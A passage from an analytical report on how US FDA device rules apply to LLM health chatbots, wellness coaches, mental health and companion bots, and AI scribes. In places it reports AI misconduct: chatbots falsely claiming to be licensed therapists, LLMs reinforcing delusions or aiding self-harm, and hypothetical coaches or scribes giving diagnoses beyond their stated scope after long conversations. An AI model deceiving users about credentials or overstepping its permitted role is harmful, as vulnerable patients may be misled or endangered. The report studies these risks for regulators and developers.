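- helping patients ask their doctor suitable questions about a condition
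- matching patients with clinical trials that may suit them
- identifying a pill from its shape, color or imprint
- finding the nearest doctor or hospital
- comparing the prices of drugs at local pharmacies

Educational software can filter its information to suit the patient's characteristics. This matters for LLMs because tailoring an explanation to the reader is one of their main advantages over an encyclopedia. A chatbot that explains type 2 diabetes in simple language to a newly diagnosed 70-year-old, and suggests questions for the next appointment, closely fits the FDA's description of educational software.

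The software must not, however, be intended to perform "any clinical assessment". Saying that heart failure can cause swollen ankles is educational, but saying that this user's swollen ankles are probably due to heart failure is an assessment. Readers of a textbook have to make that connection themselves, whereas an LLM will often make it when asked, so a user can turn an educational conversation into a diagnostic one by adding, "Could that be what I have?"

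Test results are similarly difficult because the exclusion for displaying laboratory results covers general background information but not interpretation. A chatbot can therefore show a patient's potassium level and explain what potassium does in the body. If it infers from the level and the patient's medications that their kidneys may be failing, it is interpreting the result. Repeating the laboratory's own note that a value is high is probably still display. But the FDA regulates software that analyzes blood glucose monitor readings and alerts the user when they fall outside a set range, so a company risks regulation if it has the model look for abnormal values itself.

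A product's accuracy does not determine whether it is a device. The FDA acknowledged in its herb and drug example that a generative app giving false information about interactions "may still not meet the definition of a device". It asked developers to consider whether generative AI was the right technology for giving patients access to known information. That advice is sensible, but a company whose product only educates does not have to follow it.

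### Symptom checkers and advice on when to seek care

For products that do more than educate, the most important policy is the FDA's policy on device software functions and mobile medical applications. The agency first issued it in 2013, and FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* lists the September 2022 version as the latest revision. That version predates most consumer use of LLMs and contains nothing specific to them.

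The FDA generally does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that helps patients manage their own conditions "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions". It does regulate software that analyzes a particular patient's information and gives that patient or a caregiver "patient-specific diagnosis or treatment recommendations".

Two of the examples under enforcement discretion come close to what people ask of a chatbot. In one, software uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional. In the other, software uses a questionnaire about symptoms to recommend the most appropriate type of health care facility. The FDA also lists both on its website, where it describes all the listed software as posing a lower risk to the public.

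The agency does not explain how a list of possible conditions differs from a patient-specific diagnosis. The checklist example suggests three differences: the software deals with common symptoms, it gives several possibilities, and it helps the user decide when to see a professional. A chatbot that lists four possible causes of a cough and says when to see a doctor resembles this example, but one that tells the user he has bronchitis and should take amoxicillin does not.

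The table below compares some requests with the FDA's closest examples. The last column is an inference and assumes that a company offers a product specifically for that purpose. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could also argue that the chatbot has no medical purpose.

| Request | Closest FDA example | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| "What should I ask my cardiologist?" | Helping patients ask suitable questions | Not a device |
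| "Can I take this herb with my antidepressant?" | Reporting interactions described in the literature | Enforcement discretion, unless the model recommends an alternative |
| "Which screening tests should I have at 50?" | Preventive recommendations from well-known authorities, based on age, sex and risk factors | Enforcement discretion |
| "What could be causing my headaches?" | Symptom checklist | Enforcement discretion, by analogy |
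| "Do I need the emergency room?" | Questionnaire recommending a type of facility | Enforcement discretion, by analogy |
| "Is the mole in this photo dangerous?" | Analyzing an image of a skin lesion and assessing its risk | Regulated |
| "How much insulin should I take with dinner?" | Insulin dose calculator | Regulated |

The FDA's symptom checker example applies to an LLM only by analogy, because a doctor can approve a checklist's advice for every combination of symptoms in advance, but not an LLM's. In 2024 the FDA wrote that its policies cover "certain, specific intended uses and products" that it understands to be low risk, and that generative products might not be within their scope. A generative symptom checker could therefore do the same job as the one in the FDA's example and still not qualify, because the technology adds a risk of false or unexpected answers. The January 2026 guidances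 did not settle whether the policies cover generative products.

These examples also contrast oddly with the rules for professionals. The FDA regulates the tool that advises doctors whether to transfer a stroke patient, but it does not intend to regulate a questionnaire that tells patients at home what kind of facility they need, even though some may be having a stroke. Under the policy for professionals, urgency is a reason to regulate a tool, but the questionnaire example does not mention urgency.

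Similarly, to qualify for the exclusion, a tool that lists possible diagnoses for a doctor must explain the basis for them, but the symptom-checklist example has no such condition. In these respects, the FDA is more lenient toward some software for patients than toward comparable software for doctors. One possible justification is that a simple questionnaire mostly sends people to professionals, who then make the medical decisions. This justification is weaker for software that tells somebody to stay at home.

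The FDA extends enforcement discretion to coaching apps that encourage people with chronic conditions such as diabetes or heart disease to eat well, exercise or take medication on schedule. Patients must be able to use the app safely without active professional supervision, and the maker must not intend it to replace or discourage treatment for serious conditions. An LLM coach fits this policy when it reminds a patient to take her tablets, but it makes a treatment recommendation if it agrees with her that she no longer needs them.

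### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, the same month as the guidances. It is a harder case than ordinary ChatGPT because OpenAI designed it specifically for health questions. Users can connect their medical records and wellness apps so that the model can use their lab results, summaries of medical visits, and sleep, activity and diet data in its answers. Business Standard's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health, but it won't diagnose or treat you* lists Apple Health, MyFitnessPal, Peloton, Weight Watchers, Function, AllTrails and Instacart among the available apps. Nothing connects by default, and users have to approve each app separately.

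OpenAI first opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and planned to extend it to all users on the web and iOS within weeks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*, users could connect medical records only in the United States, through the health data company b.well Connected Health.

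OpenAI describes the product as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company gives several examples of what the product can do, and the FDA would probably treat them differently from one another.

Helping a user prepare for a doctor's appointment closely matches an FDA example of patient education, so this function is probably not a device. Comparing insurance options has no medical purpose, even when the comparison draws on the user's past care. Software that gives advice on diet and exercise can qualify as wellness software if the advice is unrelated to treating disease. Collecting and displaying medical records also likely falls outside the device definition.

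Helping users "understand recent test results" is harder to classify. If ChatGPT Health explains what a cholesterol test measures and repeats the laboratory's reference range, it provides background information. But the main reason to connect medical records is that the model can then relate a result to the user's earlier results, medications and diagnoses, which is much closer to interpretation.

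OpenAI also says the product can help people understand patterns over time. The FDA extends enforcement discretion to software that shows trends in vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. A chart of six months of blood pressure readings fits that description, but an explanation that the readings have risen because a drug has stopped working does not, since it assesses the patient's treatment.

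OpenAI's best arguments are that every purpose it names can be served without diagnosing or treating anyone, and that it states this limit openly. But the product's design is also evidence of intent, and a product that reads a person's medical records is harder to describe as general-purpose than a chatbot that also writes poems. Users who connect their records will sometimes ask what condition they have or whether to change a dose, and the model's responses are probably better evidence of the product's purpose than the disclaimer.

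If the chatbot usually explains information and refers decisions about diagnosis and treatment to a doctor, OpenAI's disclaimer is credible. If it regularly gives a diagnosis, OpenAI would have to rely on the symptom-checklist example, which covers a list of possible conditions, not a conclusion drawn from someone's medical records. Advice to change a dose would not fit any of the FDA's examples of enforcement discretion. OpenAI could strengthen its position by testing how often the chatbot goes beyond its stated purpose when users ask it to, and correcting it when it does.

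For consumers, the disclaimer is not evidence that the FDA has checked the product and found it suitable for everything except diagnosis.

### Access, and advice that users cannot check

Supporters of access can cite the FDA's own reasons for leaving patient education software alone, since the agency describes it as increasing patients' awareness and empowerment. A chatbot can explain a discharge letter in plain language at any hour and take as many follow-up questions as the patient has. For someone who cannot easily see a doctor, the realistic alternative may be a web search or no information at all.

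Premarket review would also be hard to apply to a product with no fixed purpose. The FDA has acknowledged that it would be unreasonable to evaluate every input a generative model might receive. A company that needed clearance for all its chatbot's health answers might make the chatbot refuse health questions. That would prevent some bad advice but also take away many useful explanations that raise no regulatory concern when they appear in a book.

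The case for more oversight is that most patients cannot review a recommendation the way Criterion 4 expects a doctor to. The FDA has warned that false statements can look authentic to users, and a polished explanation gives a patient little sign that the model has overlooked a dangerous possibility.

Showing patients the sources would help only partly. The dermatology physicians who reviewed an LLM's citations often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. That experiment did not include patients, so it did not measure how often they would make the same mistake, but they would usually have less medical knowledge to help them notice it. Patients know things about themselves that a doctor may not, such as whether they actually take their tablets, but this helps them correct the facts the model starts from more than its medical reasoning.

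Several observers doubt that the current arrangement protects consumers. pharmaphorum's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health portal* suggested that the disclaimer might do little to ease concerns, given documented cases of patients harmed by poor AI advice. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

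Gil Abinader's proposal addresses a weakness in a system based on intended use, because a patient can suffer the same harm from a wrong answer whatever the company meant the product to do. But it would be hard to carry out under the current device definition, which depends on purpose. The FDA could rely more on evidence of how people use chatbots, as its 2021 rule allows. The agency would probably need new authority from Congress to regulate a chatbot with no medical purpose.

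The Federal Register also gives the FDA's general argument for reviewing products before sale. Congress introduced premarket review partly because action against misleading labels after sale does not prevent harm to the first patients. The agency quoted the Supreme Court's description of the public as "largely beyond self-protection" in modern industrial conditions. This argument is strongest for products that recommend a dose, diagnose a disease or tell somebody that they do not need urgent care, and much weaker for a chatbot that explains a word in a medical report.

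The present rules also give companies a poor incentive. Suppose a startup builds an app for one disease, tests it on patients and advertises that it diagnoses the disease accurately. Those claims make the app a device, and the startup will probably have to seek FDA review. A large AI company can offer a chatbot that answers the same questions, make no claim about its accuracy for that disease, and argue that the chatbot has no medical purpose. The startup has given patients more evidence about its product, but it faces the greater regulatory burden.

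## Wellness products, health coaches and companion chatbots

A company that sells an app for better sleep or less stress can argue that the app is for healthy living rather than disease, though it cannot claim, as the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can, that its product has no particular connection with health. Congress accepted the healthy-living argument for some software in 2016, and the FDA's wellness guidance extends similar treatment to products outside that statutory exclusion. AI health coaches and many mental health chatbots depend on either the statutory exclusion or the guidance.

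### Two factors and two kinds of claim

The FDA defines a general wellness product as one that its maker intends only for general wellness use and that presents a low risk to the safety of users and other people. An app that also offers to diagnose sleep apnea is not a general wellness product, although the 2016 exclusion could still apply to its separate wellness functions.

The FDA accepts two kinds of claim as general wellness. One is a pure wellness claim, which mentions no disease and concerns weight, fitness, relaxation or stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function. The FDA interprets these subjects broadly. For instance, a product may claim to improve decision-making, and software that records meals may alert the user, a doctor or a relative to unhealthy eating.

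A disease-related claim connects a healthy choice with a chronic disease. Experts must generally agree that the choice matters for that disease, and peer-reviewed publications or official statements from professional organizations can serve as evidence that they do. The maker may claim only that the choice "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. The FDA's examples include software that coaches people with migraine in breathing and relaxation, and software that tracks the sleep, work and exercise of people with anxiety.

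According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), low-risk software that makes only wellness claims falls outside the device definition, while software that makes a disease-related claim depends on the FDA's enforcement discretion. Physical products depend on that discretion whichever kind of claim they make. A fitness company could therefore rely on the statute for a coaching app that makes only wellness claims, and on FDA policy for the accompanying wristband.

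Neither position is an endorsement, and the FDA's statement that coverage does not establish safety or effectiveness applies to products of both kinds.

### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

The 2019 version of the guidance had no specific criteria for wearable sensors. In May 2025 the FDA met twice with WHOOP about its fitness tracker's blood pressure feature, and on July 14 it sent the company a warning letter. Only weeks earlier, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy had told a House committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables, including WHOOP's (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025, *Blood Pressure Rising*).

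The FDA argued that blood pressure estimates are inherently diagnostic. It also wrote that, even if WHOOP had made only wellness claims, estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function". A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves and go without treatment. The FDA listed stroke, heart attack and kidney failure among the possible results. It added that it actively regulates other blood pressure monitors.

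WHOOP refused to disable its blood pressure feature after an FDA warning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). In January 2026 the FDA included a very similar product among its examples of general wellness products. The example is a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, provided its maker has validated the blood pressure values. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* called the revision a step back from the warning letter.

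The dispute formally ended on June 17, 2026. FDA wrote in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified", but it did not concede that the feature is not a device. It cited both the new guidance and changes that WHOOP had made to the product and its labeling, without describing the changes. Other companies therefore cannot tell from the letter whether they could get the same outcome without changing their own products or labeling.

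### What sensors may now report

The FDA may now treat a product as general wellness if it uses non-invasive sensing to estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability solely for wellness. The product has to meet six conditions:

1. It is non-invasive and not implanted.
2. It involves no intervention or technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls.
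3. Its maker does not intend it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, prevent or treat a disease.
4. Its maker does not intend it to substitute for a device that the FDA has authorized.
5. Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management.
6. It shows no values that mimic clinical ones, unless its maker has validated them through testing or published literature.

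A product that meets these conditions may display values, ranges, trends and personal baselines, and relate them to sleep, activity, stress or recovery. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) describes this as a shift in what the agency considers low risk.

The shift does not extend to products that pierce the skin. One FDA example is a wearable that uses tiny needles to estimate blood glucose and show how the body responds to food. Its maker warns people with diabetes and prediabetes not to use it, and the FDA accepts that its claim is about general wellness. The device still does not qualify as a general wellness product because even minimally invasive technology is not low risk, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) noted.

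Five features disqualify a product if they appear in its labeling, advertising, user interface or functionality:

- references to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds
- alerts or prompts that recommend or require specific clinical action or medical management
- treatment guidance meant to inform or direct medical management
- claims of clinical accuracy or equivalence, of being medical grade, or of substituting for an authorized device
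- a stated purpose of diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease

Taken literally, the first of these would rule out every claim that refers to a disease, including the claim that exercise may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. The list comes after the rules on sensors, so the FDA probably means it only for products that report body measurements. A company whose health coach uses sensor data would still be safer making only wellness claims that don't mention a disease.

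When a reading falls outside the range appropriate for wellness use, the product may also notify the user that evaluation by a health professional may be helpful. The notice must not name a disease, describe the reading as abnormal, pathological or diagnostic, or include a clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation. The product also may not provide ongoing alerts or monitoring to manage a disease.

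Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) describes the guidance as largely a win for industry, but one that "raises as many questions as it answers" about sensors. An LLM raises further questions because users can ask it what a sensor reading means.

### A sleep and fitness coach built on an LLM

The Congressional Research Service noted that developers do not always know whether AI analysis accompanying a wearable falls under the wellness policy. Suppose a company sells a wristband that tracks sleep and activity and estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor. The company has validated the estimates and makes only wellness claims. An LLM coach in the company's app can read the band's data. A user asks about her sleep, then about her blood pressure, and finally whether she has hypertension.

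The table applies the FDA's rules to replies the coach might give as the conversation goes on. The results are inferences, because the FDA gives no example of a conversation.

| | What the reply does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports that she slept 40 minutes less than usual this week, mostly after late workouts | Acceptable: a trend related to activity |
| 2 | Gives last night's blood pressure as 138/88, above her usual range | Acceptable if the value is the validated one; otherwise breaks condition 6 |
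| 3 | Adds that evaluation by a health professional may be helpful | Acceptable notice |
| 4 | Calls the reading abnormal, or compares it with 130/80, a common threshold for hypertension | Breaks the rules for notices; the comparison is also a disqualifying feature |
| 5 | Answers that her readings suggest hypertension | Breaks condition 3, by offering a diagnosis |
| 6 | Tells her to ask her doctor for a particular drug | Breaks condition 5, by guiding medical management |
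| 7 | Assures her that the band is accurate enough to replace an arm cuff | Breaks condition 4 |

Conditions 1 and 2 mainly concern the wristband, so the conversation does not obviously affect them.

The coach's second reply could break condition 6 even without mentioning disease. The company validated the sensor's estimate, but an LLM might misread a number or average several nights into a figure that nobody has tested.

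The fifth reply would be no safer if the coach told the user that she did *not* have hypertension. That is also a diagnosis, and if it is wrong, it gives her the false reassurance that worried the FDA in the WHOOP case. Declining to answer is much safer, though a refusal that repeats the user's word "hypertension" still literally refers to a disease in the user interface. The FDA is unlikely to regulate a product for that, but it has not written an exception.

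One bad reply would not necessarily make the coach a device, since its status depends on intended use. But the FDA says a disqualifying feature can appear in a product's functionality, and users of a blood pressure feature will predictably ask about hypertension. A company that let its coach routinely answer such questions could not easily call the answers accidental.

If the product has no sensor and the user types in a reading from a pharmacy's cuff, the six conditions may not apply, because the product has not sensed anything. Telling her whether the reading means hypertension would still go beyond general wellness.

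### What a developer can restrict

The most reliable restriction is to withhold blood pressure data from the model. A conventional program can display the validated number while the model discusses only sleep and exercise. If the company wants the coach to mention blood pressure, it could give the model only whether the reading is within the user's usual range, so that the model has no number to misstate or compare with a threshold.

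The company can also write the notice about seeing a professional and have a conventional program display it, so that the model does not generate the wording. Another program could check the coach's replies for diagnoses, thresholds and advice about medication before the user sees them. A filter that blocks every disease name would make the coach less useful. For example, the coach could not explain that the band is unsuitable for monitoring hypertension.

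Testing should use long conversations. Each question in the example follows naturally from the one before. A model that refuses a direct request for a diagnosis may still give one after ten friendly messages about sleep.

Emergencies make these restrictions harder to apply. If a user reports chest pain, the coach should tell her to call for emergency help, but prompting a specific clinical action is one of the disqualifying features. The developer could argue that the advice responds to her symptoms rather than a sensor reading, and could cite the FDA's leniency toward questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. This argument may fail, but the company should keep the emergency message anyway, because saying only that evaluation "may be helpful" would serve her much worse, even though it would fit the wellness rules better.

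### Stress, anxiety and depression

Mental health chatbots face a similar problem, even though they use no sensors. The FDA distinguishes managing stress from treating an anxiety disorder, but that distinction is hard to maintain in conversation because people often describe stress and anxiety disorders in the same words.

A company might make a disease-related claim, for example that talking to its chatbot "may help living well with" depression. That wording fits the wellness guidance, but experts would also have to generally accept that the activity matters for people with depression. Exercise and sleep have that support. A claim about conversation with a chatbot would be much harder to defend, though a chatbot that only encouraged exercise and regular sleep might qualify.

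The FDA has a separate policy of enforcement discretion for some software that helps people with psychiatric diagnoses. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) gives examples, including an app with a "skill of the day", a behavioral technique that patients can use when their anxiety increases, and software that provides education, reminders or motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. Venable (2025) summarized the FDA's position as three tiers: apps with motivational tips are not devices, apps that build skills for coping with anxiety may qualify for enforcement discretion, and therapeutic apps for diagnosed psychiatric disorders need premarket review.

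An LLM can pass through all three tiers in a few minutes. It might encourage a user who has had a bad day, teach him a breathing exercise, and then use cognitive behavioral therapy techniques to challenge his belief that he is worthless. If he has told the chatbot he has depression, the last step looks a lot like treatment. A developer can stay closer to the "skill of the day" example by having the model choose from exercises clinicians have written instead of composing its own.

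### The advisory committee meeting of November 2025

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI mental health devices. By then the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health, and fewer than 20 digital mental health devices that did not use AI. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), but several speakers discussed them.

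The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical LLM therapy device that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depressive disorder. Members thought it could give people earlier and wider access to care, but worried that it might miss signs of self-harm, invent advice or encourage dependence. They thought selling the device without a prescription would be considerably riskier, and letting it diagnose and treat people who had never seen a clinician would be riskier still. They said that current AI cannot reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts. They were strongly uncomfortable with over-the-counter or autonomous use by children and adolescents.

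The riskiest version of the hypothetical device was for people who felt sad, had no diagnosis and had not spoken to a professional. Such people can already talk to a wellness chatbot. Its maker claims to offer support, not diagnosis or treatment, but a user may not notice much difference.

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether the FDA can separate wellness products from medical ones. Thomas Hull, a psychologist, presented Slingshot AI's app Ash, which supports people with stress and relationship problems. He argued that generative wellness products can remain low risk under the existing guidance and that well-designed ones meet a real need. He said Ash tries to keep wellness apart from medical use by repeatedly telling users that it cannot diagnose them and that they must pair it with professional care. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research organization NCHR, called the distinction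 flawed because the categories overlap and a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis.

Zuckerman's objection is a strong argument against relying on disclosures, which do not determine how a chatbot responds when someone who came to talk about a breakup mentions suicide. Safeguards that detect a crisis and bring in a human would protect users better. But it does not follow that every supportive chatbot needs premarket review, particularly if its maker can show that those safeguards work.

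Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can treat mental illness. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described a randomized trial in which his team's generative chatbot, Therabot, strongly improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The team trained it on expert-written material after earlier versions, trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective answers. Staff monitored every message during the trial and intervened when necessary. The results are therefore weak evidence for a wellness app that uses a different model without staff monitoring.

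The committee wanted precise definitions of therapy and wellness to tell them apart, but the FDA did not provide them in the wellness guidance it issued two months later. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page on the website of the app company veisund, found no FDA guidance on mental health chatbots and no second meeting by September 29, 2026. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had grown to 1,614 authorizations but still included no generative AI product for a mental health condition. In July the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription digital treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but it is not conversational AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on generative AI-enabled medical devices in general, including how to assess their risks.

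### Companion chatbots

Users turn to companion chatbots for friendship, romance or conversation. A chatbot promoted only for companionship or entertainment has no medical purpose, so its maker may not need the wellness policy. Loneliness is not a disease, and the FDA accepts claims about relaxation and self-esteem as general wellness claims.

Sneha Dave of Generation Patient asked the FDA at the November meeting to regulate AI companions as medical devices. She said many teenagers and young adults with chronic conditions use them, and that the companions often serve as mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients whose relationships with AI tools undermined their intention to spend more time with other people. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists "unhealthy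 parasocial relationships" (one-sided attachments) among the risks of therapy chatbots.

This harm is unusual because a companion can cause it while working as its maker intended. The harm does not make the companion a device, since the legal definition depends on purpose, not danger. The FDA would have a better case against a companion that presents itself as a clinician. Two university researchers, Agnew and Ong, told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. A company would struggle to call a character entertainment if the character claimed a license and offered to treat depression. If a user had created the character, it would be less clear whether the claim counted as the company's own.

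### Whether low risk covers harm from words

A wellness chatbot must also be low risk. The FDA asks whether a product is invasive, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls are applied. Its examples of products that fail are all physical: tanning lamps, implants, skin lasers, electrical stimulation to improve memory, and a fitness test that draws blood from a vein.

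The question about interventions and technology is broad enough to cover chatbots, even though they are neither invasive nor implanted. Agnew and Ong presented evidence that LLMs can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance, including help with self-harm. The FDA also recommends considering whether it actively regulates products of the same type. The agency regulates computerized behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders and requires well-controlled clinical trials for such products. Regardless of how a maker labels its chatbot, the FDA could therefore reasonably decide that one offering similar therapy is not low risk.

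Other parts of the guidance make this interpretation less likely in practice. The FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate, but does not regard this as a safety risk "in the absence of disease or medical condition claims". That is sensible for a count of calories burned but makes little sense for a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, who is in the same danger however the company advertises the product. The agency also accepts wrist-worn blood pressure estimates, which shows that it can treat a product as low risk even when it actively regulates similar ones.

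For blood pressure, the FDA addressed the risk of wrong information by requiring validated values. A company can compare its wristband's estimates with readings from a cuff. The FDA has set no comparable condition for what a wellness chatbot tells its users. The agency could expect companies to test how their chatbots respond to people who describe delusions or plans to harm themselves, including late in a long conversation. Under the current guidance, a company can treat a stress-management chatbot as low risk without testing this.

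## Which generative AI products now fall outside premarket review

Most LLM tools that can enter the US market without premarket review today could have done so in 2025. The January 2026 guidances mainly affected tools that suggest a single diagnosis or treatment to a doctor, and wellness coaching tools that use certain sensor readings. Software that interprets medical images, warns of emergencies or gives consumers a specific diagnosis is still a regulated device.

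The table compares ten kinds of product under the old guidances (2022 for decision support, 2019 for wellness) and the new ones. Some kinds have two rows because a small difference in what the tool does changes its classification. The classifications are analysis, not FDA findings. Neither guidance classifies LLM products, and the FDA was still consulting on generative devices in August 2026. Each row applies to a tool that does only what the row describes and meets every criterion the row does not mention.

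| Product | Before January 2026 | Now | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers clinicians' questions from literature and guidelines | Not a device | Not a device | Criterion 4: whether clinicians can check the basis |
| Summarizes a patient's chart | Not a device | Not a device | Criterion 1: no images, waveforms or closely spaced readings |
| Writes a note from a recorded consultation | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Purpose: it records and does not recommend |
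| Lists several possible diagnoses for a clinician | Not a device | Not a device | Criterion 3 |
| Gives a clinician one diagnosis | Device | Enforcement discretion if the alternatives are highly improbable | Criterion 3 |
| Lists several treatments for a clinician | Not a device | Not a device | Criterion 3 |
| Gives a clinician one treatment | Device | Enforcement discretion if no other option is clinically appropriate | Criterion 3 |
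| Summarizes a radiologist's written findings for a report | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Criterion 3 |
| Does the same and adds one diagnosis | Device | Enforcement discretion, on the same condition as other single answers | Criterion 3 |
| Interprets scans or photographs of the body | Device | Device | Criterion 1 |
| Warns clinicians that a patient is deteriorating | Device | Device | Criterion 4: urgency; often Criterion 1 too |
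| Lists possible causes of a consumer's symptoms and says when to seek care | Enforcement discretion, by analogy | Enforcement discretion, by analogy | The FDA's 2022 policy on device software |
| Gives a consumer a specific diagnosis or treatment | Device | Device | Criterion 3: the user is not a professional |
| Coaches users on sleep, exercise or stress | Not a device, or enforcement discretion | Not a device, or enforcement discretion | Wellness claims and low risk |
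| Does the same using blood pressure estimates from a wristband | Device, in the FDA's view in 2025 | Enforcement discretion | The wellness guidance's six conditions |

### What moved and what stayed

Tools that answer questions from the literature, summarize charts or list several options could already avoid review under the exclusion Congress wrote in 2016. Their makers gained some flexibility in 2026. The FDA had previously recommended explaining a product's "algorithm logic or methods", and some people doubted that makers of sophisticated AI tools could do this in practice. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) interprets the new wording as accepting other descriptions of the general approach. An LLM maker that cannot describe its model's logic might instead describe how the tool finds and quotes guidelines.

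Four rows changed from device to enforcement discretion. In three, the tool gives a clinician one answer, whereas the old policy required several. The fourth is the coach that uses blood pressure estimates, the kind of feature that led to the FDA's 2025 warning letter to WHOOP.

Honigman notes that the FDA also removed two examples of regulated software from the decision support guidance. One tool identified patients with possible opioid addiction from medical information, family history, prescription patterns and geographic data. The other recommended a specific cancer drug based on the patient's diagnosis and pathologist-confirmed biopsy results. Honigman presumes that the FDA would now exercise enforcement discretion for both.

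That is probably right for the cancer tool, whose maker might even be able to rely on the statute. The tool uses the same information as the FDA's new non-device example, which tells a doctor that a patient is in the approved population for a cancer drug. The two products differ mainly in the wording of their output.

The case that the opioid tool falls outside premarket review is weaker. Removing the example does not show that addiction would be the only plausible explanation for a patient's prescriptions, or that accepted sources support using geographical data to diagnose addiction.

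The January 2026 guidances gave no comparable relief to software that interprets images, warns of patient deterioration or gives consumers specific advice. According to Covington, early drafts of the decision support guidance proposed enforcement discretion for some consumer tools. The FDA dropped the idea in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026. The agency also planned to revise its separate policy on device software, which covers symptom checkers, during the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. The 2022 version is still the latest on its list.

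### How large the deregulation was

Early accounts differed on the size of the change. Fierce Healthcare wrote in the headline of *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market* that the agency was easing regulation of AI-enabled devices. The insurer Medmarc wrote in *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* that the revised guidance "significantly relaxes" the requirements for decision support software.

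Lawyers were mostly more cautious, though Nixon Peabody's *For 2026 FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026) described "a marked shift". Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) found the overall framework intact despite its title. The National Law Review article predicted that the guardrails would make the impact "more modest than many product developers would have hoped". As noted earlier, Covington and Honigman also rejected the more dramatic descriptions.

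The cautious lawyers are right that the statute has not changed and that the FDA still holds that software giving a single specific answer falls outside the exclusion. Before 2026, the maker of a diagnosis or treatment tool could already avoid review by having it offer several reasonable options.

MedTech Dive found no generative products on the market that had already been through FDA review, so the new policy mostly removed legal risk from products that companies were already selling or wanted to build. According to Honigman, the 2022 guidance had made many manufacturers realize that software they sold as unregulated, such as tools that produce risk scores, might count as a medical device.

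For LLM tools, however, the practical effect could be larger than four rows suggest. A doctor who asks a chatbot what is wrong with a patient often wants a direct answer, and the old policy gave developers a reason not to provide one. According to the National Law Review article, critics including Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, worried that companies might deliberately limit their products' capabilities to avoid uncertainty about costly regulation. The new policy's effect is hard to measure because the features that companies held back were never on the market.

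For generative AI, the decision support changes are probably more significant than the wellness changes. The decision support guidance lets an LLM give a doctor a diagnosis. The wellness guidance increased the range of sensor readings that an LLM coach can use, but it still prevents the coach from explaining what they mean medically. Several people told Fierce Healthcare that the wellness changes were more significant, which is plausible for companies that make wristbands and rings.

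### Documentation software and AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Unlike the tools above, a scribe that only documents care may not need to meet Criteria 1 to 4, which apply to one of the five exclusions. Another exclusion covers administrative support, which may include clinical documentation, as the FDA's 2024 discussion document suggested. If so, the maker of a scribe does not have to explain the basis of each note or show that it relies on accepted sources.

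This is a fairly weak basis for a large category of products, because a discussion document is not guidance and writing a clinical note is not much like billing, scheduling or managing inventory. A scribe's maker has a stronger argument that software intended only to record what people said does not diagnose or treat anyone and so does not meet the device definition. That argument applies only as long as the scribe does nothing beyond recording.

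Danzis and Dworkin, two Covington lawyers, wrote that a documentation function might be non-device decision support, come under enforcement discretion, or fall outside the decision support framework altogether. One scribe could do all three in a single note. Suppose a patient mentions that she is tired and always cold, and the doctor does not comment. The scribe could respond in several ways:

- It writes "reports fatigue and feeling cold" in the patient's history. This records the conversation.
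- It adds "consider hypothyroidism, anemia or depression" to the assessment. The doctor said none of this, so the scribe is now suggesting diagnoses and has to meet all four criteria.
- It writes only "hypothyroidism". This is a single diagnosis, and the single-recommendation policy would probably not cover it, because fatigue has many common causes.
- It prepares an order for a thyroid test and leaves it for the doctor to sign. This recommends a specific next step.

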